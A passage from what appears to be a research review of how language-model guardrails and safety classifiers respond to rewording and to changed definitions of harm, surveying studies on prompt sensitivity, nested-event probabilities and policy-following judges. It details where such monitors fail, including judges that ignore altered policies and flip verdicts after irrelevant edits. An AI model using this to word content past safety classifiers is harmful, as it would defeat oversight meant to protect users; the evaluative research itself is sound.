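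It is reasonable for the estimate to move less on hearsay, which is weaker evidence than something one knows. Jhang's data record only whether each sentence should raise or lower the estimate, so they can't show whether the models discounted hearsay by the right amount. In several models, the reported wording also made the estimate move the wrong way more often, which is harder to defend. For a guardrail, the comparable change would be from "the user has a safety harness" to "the user says he has a safety harness". The two sentences describe different evidence, so the estimate should probably change even though the harm predicate stays the same.

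### Whether the scoring method is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across versions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, when they counted the option it gave the highest probability as its answer. When they instead let Gemma-2 write its answer and had another language model judge whether it matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

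The objection is convincing for benchmarks that penalise a correct answer in the wrong format, but it applies less well to the studies of probability. Models answer OptimismBench and the forecasting tests with a number, and 60% is different from 50% in any format. If a guardrail uses the probability of a "yes" token as its estimate, evidence that this probability is fragile is a reason to distrust the guardrail. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, accordingly count variation in the probability of the same response as part of a model's sensitivity. The models that Zhuang and colleagues trained to answer through option letters might be steadier than Gemma-2, whose developers did not train it specifically for that use.

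A model's overall accuracy can also stay stable while its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of answers from two of the models, and for 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 versions changed whether the model was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. Gains on some questions cancel losses on others in an average score, but a guardrail classifies each request separately.

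*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), tests the kind of model that Hua and colleagues used for scoring. Five models judged texts by criteria such as correctness, helpfulness and clarity, using five versions of each set of instructions. In one version, the models decided whether a response was "understandable", and in another, whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". They had to answer yes or no or give a score, so answers in the wrong format are unlikely to explain the results.

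Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the models judged the same texts repeatedly with identical instructions and almost no randomness. With reworded instructions, it fell to an average of 0.40 in their breakdown by type of judgement, though they give 0.24 in their summary. Ten human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The rewordings differed somewhat in meaning, since people rated their similarity as tasks at 76 out of 100, but the annotators' agreement suggests that these differences explain only a small part of the models' disagreement.

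The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions to the model under test but kept the judge's instructions fixed, and the judge had the correct answer to compare with. Subasic and colleagues varied the judge's instructions. Their models were most consistent when checking whether a text followed from the evidence provided (kappa 0.69), and much less consistent when rating open-ended answers (0.28) or the overall quality of a dialogue (0.26). Estimating whether an answer will lead to harm is more like rating open-ended answers, because there is no correct answer to consult.

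Evidence from inside the models also suggests that scoring does not fully explain prompt sensitivity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures how small changes to a prompt alter the combined effects of its words on a model's output. Across 50 open models, this measure agreed well with the consistency of the models' answers. The tests used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how much the same changes would shift a model's estimate of the probability of harm.

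When Subasic and colleagues kept the instructions identical but raised the randomness to a common setting, kappa fell to 0.39, about as low as the average for reworded instructions without the randomness. A tester who ran a guardrail once with each version of a harm definition at that setting could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the wording.

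## Language models asked about broader and narrower events

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that changes only the severity qualifier in a harm definition, for example from "injured" to "seriously injured", and records the probability a language model gives each version. Such an experiment may have been overlooked, because the question falls between research on forecasting, human judgement and content safety. For now, the evidence has to come from tests of other nested events and tests that make a situation gradually worse.

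### The missing experiment

The experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could describe a situation, such as a motorcyclist setting out on a 500-kilometre trip, and ask a model in separate conversations for the probability of each of these events:

- someone is injured or killed
- at least one person is injured or killed
- someone is seriously injured or killed
- someone is injured, but nobody seriously or fatally

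The wordings with "someone" and "at least one person" describe the same event, so any difference between their estimates is an error, and its size is a baseline for judging the effects of the other changes. The last event is narrower than "someone is injured or killed" but milder, so it helps separate the effect of narrowing a definition from the effect of making the harm more serious. Its probability and the probability of "someone is seriously injured or killed" should add up to the probability of "someone is injured or killed".

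The researchers would then replace the motorcyclist with a car driver. Based on the British casualty records, adding "seriously" should lower the log-odds by roughly 0.8 for the motorcyclist and 1.7 for the driver. If a model's answers to one question had a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, 20 repeats of each wording would measure each decrease with a standard error of about 0.16, which is small enough to distinguish the two. The model would have to answer in fractions of a percent or supply its token scores. Asking every question twice, with and without the AI's answer in the description, would also test the log-odds rule.

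### Wrong order and wrong gap

A model can put nested events in the wrong order, or it can get the order right and misjudge the distance between them. Suppose the correct probabilities are 3% for an injury and 0.3% for a serious injury, and a guardrail blocks anything above 1%. Three invented models all get the 3% right:

| Model | "injured" | "seriously injured" | Order | Fall in log-odds | Verdict on "seriously injured" |
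|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3% | 0.3% | right | 2.33 | release |
| Wrong order | 3% | 4% | wrong | −0.30 | block |
| Gap too small | 3% | 2.5% | right | 0.19 | block |
| Gap too large | 3% | 0.003% | right | 6.94 | release |

An ordering test catches only the model that answers 4%. The model that answers 2.5% passes, even though its estimate makes the guardrail block an answer it should release. A model that ignored the change in wording and answered 3% both times would also pass. The model with the large gap between its estimates reaches the right verdict here by luck. If all its estimates of serious injury were a hundredth of the correct figure, none could exceed 1%, and the guardrail would never block anything under that definition.

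Most of the published tests check only the order.

### Conjunctions, familiar and unfamiliar

The most reassuring results come from Cho and Koshiyama's OptimismBench, which includes ten sets of nested events alongside its questions about opposite outcomes. In English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never gave "A and B" a higher probability than "A". Claude Haiku 4.5 made this error in 5% of comparisons and Mistral Large in 10%. The rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 comparisons per model, so a model that made no errors could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%. The same sets were also translated, and Sonnet's average error rate over ten languages was 0.5%, which makes a true rate as high as 14% less likely for that model. Haiku's average was 8.5%.

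*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results for Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe. Jev receives a situation and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. Software can compare these probabilities directly with a threshold, which makes Jev a natural candidate for a guardrail. The researchers asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original version of this task, which follows the Linda problem. It chose wrongly in all 500 runs of an edited version, giving the wrong answer a probability of about 97%.

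Jev answered one question consistently over 500 runs, but that result covers only one question, so Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more scenarios, varying the subject, the language, the phrasing and the plausibility of the added detail. Jev was wrong in 54% of the 15,000 responses. It got eleven scenarios right every time and nine wrong every time. It was right 40% of the time when the narrower event came first in the list of answers and 52% when it came second. In two scenarios, its accuracy was 0% with the answers in one order and 100% in the other.

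None of this would affect a model that applied the rule for nested events. The simplest explanation is that Jev had been trained on the Linda problem, or many discussions of it, and had learned the answer without the rule. Imperatrice and colleagues note that their results do not establish memorisation. The edited description may also have fit the activist group better, and people make more conjunction errors when the added detail seems likely.

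Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, provide better evidence that models can respond to a familiar puzzle instead of the question they were asked. They edited 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, but seeing why takes some thought. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can simply pair off and all turn maroon. Models that did well on the originals often failed the easy versions, in some cases by reusing the reasoning for the hard ones. Every model did better when the researchers kept the easy logic but changed the setting, for example to football fans who switch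 teams.

Jev went wrong when a question no longer looked like a famous one, unlike Malek's models, which went wrong when the resemblance was too strong. Relying on recognizing familiar questions could cause both errors. "Injured" against "seriously injured" is not a famous puzzle, so a perfect score on the Linda problem is poor evidence about how a model handles harm definitions, and the 30 new scenarios are more informative.

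Jev's results may still exaggerate the problem for a guardrail. Jev saw both statements together, and a reader who sees "is a librarian" beside "is a librarian and belongs to an activist group" may take the shorter one to mean a librarian who does not belong to such a group. In that case, choosing the longer one is not an error. Cho and Koshiyama avoided this ambiguity by asking for a separate probability for each event, as a guardrail would. Imperatrice and colleagues did not ask Jev for separate probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two studies comes from the models and how much from the form of the question.

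A model can answer some questions about the rule itself correctly just by tending to say yes. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested whether models reason correctly about the word "probably". For instance, if Savir and Ashwin will probably both be at a party, then Savir will probably be there. They asked 29 models 14,320 questions covering thirteen patterns of inference, three of them invalid. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where the right answer was yes and on those where it was no, and used the lower figure as its score. Random guessing would score 50%, and a model that always said yes would score zero. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance.

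The score combines all the patterns, so it doesn't show how often models fail on conjunctions alone. But the study is a useful warning for testers, because most of the models had a fixed preference for yes or for no. A model that always answers yes will agree that a serious injury implies an injury, but also that an injury implies a serious one. Hasan and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2026 study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, in which GPT-5 gave coherent numerical ratings for conjunctions and disjunctions. That study used a single fixed prompt and a model that Hasan and colleagues did not test, so both results may be right.

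### Forecasts of events that imply each other

Paleka and colleagues used pairs of real forecasting questions to test whether a model gives a narrower event a higher probability than the broader event it implies. OpenAI's o1-mini did so, by more than the study's tolerance, in 27% of 200 pairs from forecasting websites and 18% of 300 pairs from news articles. The model dates from 2024, and current ones may do better.

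These failure rates are much lower than o1-mini's rate on paraphrases, which was more than half, but the ordering rule is easier to satisfy because only a difference in the forbidden direction breaks it. If o1-mini had treated each pair as paraphrases, with differences equally likely in both directions, it would have broken the rule in about 28% of the website pairs and 27% of the news pairs. It therefore did hardly any better than a forecaster that ignored the difference in breadth on the website questions, and somewhat better on the news questions. Some pairs may have described almost equally probable events, which would make this comparison too harsh.

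Another language model wrote and checked the pairs, so a few may not have been properly nested. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem in a related test of models' confidence in their own answers. It uses two-step questions. A model should be no more confident in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step alone when it is given the answer to the first. The way the questions are built guarantees the nesting, although confidence in an answer differs from the probability of an event.

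o1-mini's estimates were inconsistent more often for broadened events than for narrowed ones. Its estimate for "A and B" fell outside the range allowed by its estimates for A and B in 24% of the website cases and 23% of the news cases. Its estimate for "A or B", which should lie between the higher of those two estimates and their sum, fell outside that range in 48% of cases in both sets. Adding "or property is damaged" to a harm definition may therefore be riskier than adding "seriously", though the published rates don't separate estimates that were too low from those that were too high.

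Paleka and colleagues also check the size of the gap. They ask for the probability of A, the probability of B given A, and the probability of both, then check whether the first two multiply to give the third. If A is injury and B is serious injury, the probability of serious injury should equal the probability of injury times the share of injuries that are serious. o1-mini failed this check in 41% of the website cases and 66% of the news cases, much more often than it failed the check on order.

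Results on the gap check also track a forecaster's accuracy more closely. Across the forecasters in the study, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was 0.92 for the gap check on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions, compared with 0.51 and 0.21 for the ordering check. The study covered a limited selection of forecasters, and part of the correlation arises because better models do better at most things. Still, the gap check is the better choice for anyone with time for only one.

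The study's tolerance is also too loose for rare harms here. A model could assign a probability of 0.2% to injury and 2% to serious injury and still pass.

### Stronger evidence and graver situations

OptimismBench includes a "dose-response" test, in which the event stays the same while the evidence for it gets steadily stronger or weaker. Each sequence has four descriptions, and the estimate should move in the same direction at every step. Cho and Koshiyama found reversals in 28% to 33% of the 72 steps in English, depending on the model. Gemini Flash 3 reached 47% in Japanese, close to the 50% that random movement would produce.

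Sonnet and Opus made no conjunction errors in English, but they did no better here than Haiku or Mistral Large. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that further training corrects mistakes with a one-step rule more easily than it teaches consistent updating over several steps. The similar rates could also mean that some steps are ambiguous because they add a detail that a sensible reader might interpret either way.

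The test varies the evidence, not the severity of the outcome, so it cannot replace the missing experiment. It is relevant to the 2026 rule, which compares the probability of the same harm in two situations. If releasing an answer makes the harm more likely but the model's estimate falls, the calculated change in log-odds is negative, and the guardrail releases the answer at any positive threshold.

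Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Typedbench*, did vary severity, though in the situation and not in a harm definition. They wrote four ladders of five customer complaints. One starts with a typo in a settings menu, continues through a slow page, a failing export and a user who can't log in, and ends with a whole team locked out two hours before payroll runs. Jev and five open models of the same kind rated the severity of each complaint. These are the results on a five-level scale from 0 to 4:

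| Model | Ladders in the right order | Average rating of the mildest complaints (intended: 0) | Average rating of the gravest (intended: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4 of 4 | 0.05 | 3.99 |
| Kev-9B | 3 of 4 | 0.45 | 3.66 |
| Kev-4B | 3 of 4 | 0.52 | 3.51 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 2 of 4 | 1.33 | 3.18 |
| Kev-0.8B | 2 of 4 | 1.43 | 2.95 |
| Laya, English version | 1 of 4 | 1.22 | 2.96 |

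The weaker models make both kinds of error. They get the order wrong on at least half of the ladders, and they compress their ratings into too narrow a range. Kev-0.8B, for example, separates a typo from a payroll emergency by only about 1.5 levels. Some of this compression comes from how the ratings are calculated. Each rating is an average of the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives them, so at the bottom of the scale uncertainty can only push the average up. Uncertainty has the same effect on estimates for very rare harms, because a probability can't go below zero.

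Jev also kept every ladder in order on three-level and ten-level scales. On the ten-level scale, its most probable level matched the intended one for only half of the complaints. This is weak evidence that Jev misjudged the gaps between complaints, because the intended levels only follow each complaint's position in the ladder, and there is no way to establish that a slow page, for example, should be exactly a 2.

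Another part of the benchmark showed a clearer inconsistency. Jev correctly judged whether each of 300 customer requests broke a company's rules. It also rated the severity of each violation, with 0 meaning that the request broke no rule. Sharma and colleagues report that it gave a 0 to a third of the requests it had just identified as violations. "Breaks a rule" and "has a severity of at least 1" describe the same event here, so a guardrail could produce opposite results for the same request depending on which question it used.

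Like people, Jev did better with a single scale than with conjunctions, which is some further reason to expect fewer reversals for "seriously injured" than for "violent crime". But the ladders measure severity, and a guardrail requires an estimate of probability, which falls as nested harms become more severe.

### Why a graver event might seem more probable

People write more about serious harms than minor ones. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example that "a person dying" is more likely to appear in a collection of texts than "a person breathing", although people breathe all the time. Newspapers likewise report stabbings but not grazed knees. A model that learned how often things happen from how often people mention them would overestimate the share of injuries that are serious. It would usually still rate an injury as more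 likely than a serious injury, but make the gap between them too small. Tests that check only the order would miss this error.

Typicality could also reverse the order, as it seems to in people. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that base models give to sentences about possible and impossible events. The hardest comparison paired impossible sentences, such as one in which a car gets a parking ticket from "the brake", with possible but unusual ones, such as one in which the ticket comes from "the explorer". Every model gave the higher probability to the impossible sentence at least half the time, apparently because of associations like the one between brakes and cars. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. Similarly, when a man with a record of assault makes a request, the association between his record and the word "violent"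 might raise a model's estimate for "violent crime" above its estimate for "crime".

It is uncertain how far this finding applies when someone asks a model how likely an event is, because Michaelov and colleagues measured the probability of the sentences as text. The Jev scenarios could provide a closer test, because their added details varied in plausibility. The published averages don't separate the plausible additions from the implausible ones, but the data are public.

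A model might also treat severity as if it were probability. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, let four models check a safety report before deploying a system. Checking could lose them up to 60 points, a successful deployment earned 100, and a failure lost 150. If a hidden problem always caused a failure, checking would be worth 15 points when the chance of a problem was 10% and 105 points when it was 70%, so the decision to check should often have depended on that chance.

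The stated probability of a problem had much less influence on whether the models checked than its severity did. OpenAI's o3 checked in 40% of cases when the probability was 10%, and in 53% when it was 70%. When the severity went from negligible to high, its rate of checking rose from 15% to 89%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 60% to 81% with probability and from 51% to 98% with severity. Yet 92% to 100% of the reasons the models gave for checking, depending on the model, were about expected value.

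These are decisions, and it is reasonable to check more carefully when more is at stake. The prompt also gave the models the probability, so the experiment can't show that severity inflated their estimates of it. But Tafveez does show a danger in asking a model whether a risk is acceptable. If designers narrow "injured" to "seriously injured", the model may become stricter because the harm is worse, even if it correctly estimates that the harm is rarer.

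The missing experiment could help tell these explanations apart. If typicality is responsible, "violent" should raise the estimate for the man with a record of assault but not for someone asking about tax fraud. If uneven reporting is responsible, the gap should be too small in most situations, especially for harms that attract news coverage. If models confuse severity with probability, the estimate for "seriously injured" should be too high even where nothing in the situation suggests a grave injury, but the estimate for an equally rare mild event should not be.

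## Safety classifiers given a changed definition of harm

Safety classifiers are models that decide whether a text breaks a written safety policy. Companies use them to screen users' requests and chatbots' answers. Researchers have run something close to the missing experiment on these classifiers by changing the policy's definition of harm while keeping the text the same. The classifiers return verdicts instead of probabilities of harm, so the results can show whether the definition affects a model's answer, but not how far an estimate would fall when "injured" becomes "seriously injured".

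Many safety classifiers are ordinary language models prompted with a policy, the text to check and a question, such as whether the user's request is unsafe. Researchers often call these models judges. They have to reply in a fixed format, for example "YES-UNSAFE" or "NO-SAFE". Because the policy is part of the prompt, developers can rewrite the definition of harm without retraining the model.

Some classifiers also produce a score, in much the same way as models that answer through "yes" and "no" tokens. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of classifiers from the Chinese company Ant Group that compute this score by dividing the probability of the token "unsafe" by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe". In one mode, SingGuard returns its first verdict if the score for that verdict is high enough, and otherwise checks the text against the policy rule by rule.

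The score measures how strongly the model's output leans towards the verdict that a text breaks the policy, not how likely harm is. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.75 would mean only that three in four such texts break the policy. A question about felling a dead tree would probably score near zero because it fits none of the usual prohibited categories, but the man might well cut himself. A novelist who asks for bomb-making instructions is unlikely to build a bomb, yet the request would probably score near one. The score is therefore the wrong measure to use as a guardrail's estimate of harm.

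### Benchmarks that disagree about harm

A classifier that applies one fixed definition of harm will do badly wherever people define harm differently. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes classifiers from Alibaba with a third label, "controversial", for texts whose safety depends on the context or the policy. To find such texts, the team trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and looked for texts that the models classified differently. When the team doubled the share of safe examples, a model accepted some borderline texts that it had previously rejected. Which texts a classifier treats as harmful therefore depends partly on the mix of examples in its training, even if the written definition stays the same.

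Users can count controversial texts as unsafe or as safe, and the better choice depends on the benchmark. The team reports F1 scores, which are high only if a classifier finds most of the unsafe texts and raises few false alarms. On a benchmark called Aegis, the largest model scored 91.4 with controversial requests counted as unsafe and 76.0 with them counted as safe. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, it scored 68.8 with them counted as unsafe and 81.3 with them counted as safe. The model's ability to recognise content was the same throughout, and the order reversed because the people who labelled Aegis used a stricter definition of unsafe.

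The benchmarks' labels differed more for requests than for chatbots' answers. The Qwen Team suggests that some benchmarks label a borderline request safe on the assumption that the chatbot will answer it safely, whereas others label it unsafe in advance. This resembles the difference between defining harm as "the answer helps the user do something dangerous" and defining it as "the user asks about something dangerous".

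The "controversial" label lets users choose between two positions for the line between safe and unsafe content. To permit an entire category or prohibit something the classifier has always treated as harmless, they would need a classifier that follows a new definition.

### Thirteen judges and a changed definition

The most direct test of this is *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, by Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026). They tested 13 judges, ten of them general models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three were specialised safety classifiers: Meta's Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Their main dataset had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The judges classified them under four conditions:

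- **No definition.** The prompt only asked whether the request was unsafe.
- **Base definition.** A request was unsafe if it contained severe content about misinformation, self-harm, sex, child sexual abuse, or violence and hate. Neutral information about most of these subjects was safe.
- **Mixed definition.** Everything about self-harm became safe, and everything about sex became unsafe. The other categories stayed the same.
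- **Any-mention definition.** Any mention of the five subjects was unsafe, including a question about where to find resources on self-harm.

Human annotators had already recorded the subject and severity of each request. This let the researchers work out the correct verdict under a new definition by applying its rule to those records, without new human judgments of what was harmful.

Removing the base definition changed accuracy by about two percentage points or less on each of the study's three datasets, and accuracy was sometimes slightly higher without it. This alone doesn't show that the judges ignored the definition. It resembles the policies of the large AI companies, so a judge might reach the same verdicts from its training whether or not it used the definition.

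The altered definitions help distinguish these possibilities. Alloula and colleagues define a judge's steerability as the share of its verdicts that change when the definition changes. On the multilingual requests, the mixed and any-mention definitions should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Their accuracy under the new definitions fell by up to 15 percentage points. The judges had therefore kept many verdicts that were correct under the base definition but wrong under the one in the prompt.

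Steerability counts every changed verdict, whether or not the change is correct. A judge that answered at random would have high steerability, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Some judges were consistently more steerable than others. Those that changed more verdicts under the mixed definition also tended to change more under the any-mention definition, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability did not correlate significantly with accuracy under the base definition, so developers can't find a steerable judge by picking the one that best matches human labels on an ordinary benchmark.

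### Whether training leaves a fixed idea of harm

Alloula and colleagues explain the results by dividing a judge's task into two steps: recognising what a request is about and how severe it is, then applying the definition to reach a verdict. They propose that safety training associates certain content so strongly with the verdict "unsafe" that a few sentences in the prompt barely change the association. In Bayesian terms, the judge has a strong prior about which content is unsafe, and the written definition is weak evidence against it.

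An absurd definition helped rule out a general failure to follow instructions. The researchers told the judges that any mention of a ball sport was unsafe and everything else was safe. The judges then assessed 240 exchanges, of which 100 were about ball sports, 40 about other sports and 100 about subjects such as photosynthesis. Most judges were more than 95% accurate. Llama Guard and Nemotron did significantly worse, possibly because their developers had trained them specifically to recognise the usual kinds of harmful content.

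A harder version combined the ball-sports definition with the multilingual requests. None of the requests mentioned sport, so all were safe under that definition, however hateful or violent. Most judges got this right, but the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya model misclassified 15% to 45% of the requests, apparently because they still treated harmful content as unsafe.

In another experiment, the judges sorted requests into classes 1 and 2, with the same five subjects but no mention of safety. This more than doubled steerability on the multilingual requests, which suggests the words "safe" and "unsafe" were part of the problem. The effect on accuracy was less consistent. The figures below are balanced accuracies, which average a judge's accuracy on safe texts and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so guessing would score 50%.

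| Definition | Requests, "safe" or "unsafe" | Requests, class 1 or 2 | AI answers, "safe" or "unsafe" | AI answers, class 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 67.2% | 68.1% | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Mixed | 57.5% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Any mention | 54.1% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 49.4% |

With the mixed definition, using classes restored all the accuracy lost on requests. With the any-mention definition, it helped very little on requests and reduced accuracy on AI answers to chance. Across all the study's datasets, accuracy rose in eight of the ten comparisons with an altered definition and fell in two.

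The prompt for classes 1 and 2 also differed in other ways. The original prompt defined severe content for each subject and called a request unsafe if it was severe. The new prompt dropped severity and stated which class each kind of content belonged to. Some of the improvement may have come from these clearer instructions. The explanation based on training is plausible, particularly given the ball-sports results, but the researchers inferred it from the judges' verdicts and did not compare models before and after safety training.

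### Judges that responded to a looser policy

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, by Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), reports more favourable results. LLM judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether the agents had complied with a policy. In one test, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, changing phrases such as "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". In another, they reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three people checked each rewording and had to agree that it preserved, among other things, the policy's scope, exceptions and threshold for risk.

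| Judge | Verdicts that differed when nothing changed | Additional changes after equivalent rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should have, so these judges clearly used the policy. The change to a lenient policy also altered several times as many verdicts as equivalent rewording did, even for Gemini. Weng and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes in a policy as to real ones.

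Equivalent rewording still changes enough verdicts to matter. Moving an exception from the middle of the policy to a separate section at the start changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts, beyond the changes expected by chance. In one case, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe in every run under the original policy and safe after the researchers moved the exception, even though the exception had nothing to do with the case. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Equivalent rewording caused no changes beyond those expected by chance in the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the study.

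It is harder to establish whether the judges changed the right number of verdicts under the lenient policy. People had labelled the agent records by both a strict and a lenient standard, and the researchers chose their sample so that the two labels differed for half the records. If the 200 records in this test had the same balance, about 100 verdicts should have changed. Claude Haiku changed 64 and DeepSeek changed 141. The written policies may not match the standards the labellers used, but the judges evidently interpreted the same change of wording very differently. Even if almost all of a judge's changes are in the right direction, it may make far too few or far too many.

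The choice of records may also help explain why these judges seem so much more responsive than the ones Alloula and colleagues tested. Half of the agent records were cases where a strict and a lenient person would disagree, so safety training had probably not given the judges a firm verdict on them. By contrast, the mixed definition required judges to accept any content about self-harm, and the any-mention definition required them to reject requests for help. Both requirements conflict with how developers usually train models. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different models and kinds of text.

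### Classifiers built to follow a supplied policy

If training causes the rigidity, different training might reduce it. To train SingGuard, Bai and colleagues paired the same content with different policies and worked out the correct verdict under each. For example, narrowing a rule or adding an exemption could make a previously unsafe example safe. They tested the classifier on 2,000 examples with new or missing rules. In the table, "usual verdict" means the verdict under SingGuard's standard policy, and the comparison model is a general one that can also process images.

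| Usual verdict | Correct verdict under the supplied policy | Qwen3-VL-8B accuracy | SingGuard accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average | | 64.7% | 74.2% |

SingGuard did better overall than the general model, but only because it recognised more of the content that the supplied policy prohibited. When the policy no longer prohibited something that was usually unsafe, SingGuard was slightly less accurate than the general model. It also missed 43% of the content that only a new rule made unsafe. AI models wrote and checked the new rules, so some of the verdicts used as correct answers may be wrong.

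The average can also hide a failure to respond to the policy, since a classifier that always answered "safe" would be right half the time. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *PolicyShiftGuard* by showing a classifier the same image under two policies with opposite correct verdicts and giving credit only if it gets both right. For example, one policy might allow nudity in a medical image while the other prohibits all nudity. A classifier that ignored the policy would score zero, and one that guessed at random would score about 25%.

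| Classifier | Accuracy | Score on pairs of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% |

Three of these models got both verdicts in a pair right less often than random guessing would, so they must often have given the same verdict under both policies.

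Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on similar pairs to produce PolicyShiftGuard-7B. The training penalised the model unless its "unsafe" score for an image was higher, by a set margin, under the policy that prohibited the image than under the one that allowed it. The large improvement shows that the underlying model's rigidity is avoidable.

The improvement was smaller for unfamiliar policies. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was 86.3% accurate on policies from the same family as those in its first stage of training, but 69.9% on policies that the researchers had held back. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% on the held-back policies without this training, although it was less likely to get both halves of a pair right.

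Another classifier's results suggest that policy-following may not transfer well. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same images under five policies. The share labeled unsafe ranged from zero under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which prohibited even a picture of a couple embracing. To adapt to such differences, they developed SafeGuard-VL, a classifier rewarded during training for verdicts that matched the supplied policy. When Song and colleagues tested a version of it on their own pairs, it scored only 4.0%.

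OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is also meant to follow supplied policies. According to Alloula and colleagues, OpenAI made it by further training a general reasoning model on a policy-labelling task. Of their three specialised classifiers, it was the only one they did not single out for poor results on the ball-sports exchanges. This is a modest point in its favour, because most of the general models also did well on them. The 5% average for the altered definitions combines all the judges, so it does not show how gpt-oss-safeguard in particular performed.

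### A stable estimate may ignore the definition

Alloula and colleagues also reworded the judges' prompt in three ways that preserved the definitions, and most judges' accuracy stayed about the same. A tester who ran only this check might have called the judges reliable, even though they barely responded to changes in the definitions. As Weng and colleagues point out, a judge that ignored its policy would pass any test that used only equivalent rewordings.

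If a harm predictor estimates 2% for both "someone is injured" and "at least one person is injured", it may have identified the two as the same event. Or it may be estimating how dangerous the request seems in general, with little regard to the specific harm described.

A predictor could also adjust too little for the definition, making its estimates for "injured" and "seriously injured" too close together. Similarly, the 13 judges made only about a third of the changes that the altered definitions required.

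To tell a stable predictor from an indifferent one, testers need event-changing rewordings that should change the estimate by a large and obvious amount. For the man felling a tree, they could replace "someone is injured" with "the tree damages a building" and specify that no building stands within 200 metres. The estimate should fall almost to zero, even though the job is as dangerous as before. The ball-sports results suggest that a definition unrelated to ordinary ideas of harm would be too easy a test. A better test would describe a request that safety training teaches models to refuse, such as how to make a poison, and define harm as something the answer could hardly cause, such as a flood.

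A harm predictor might be less rigid than the judges, which changed more verdicts when the researchers removed the words "safe" and "unsafe", because a question about whether someone will be injured doesn't use those words. But developers might build a short-term guardrail by fine-tuning a chat model that has already had safety training, and train it mainly on one definition of harm. If they later changed the definition, the predictor would be in a similar position to PolicyShiftGuard with the policies that its developers held back from training.

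## Ways to make the estimate depend less on wording

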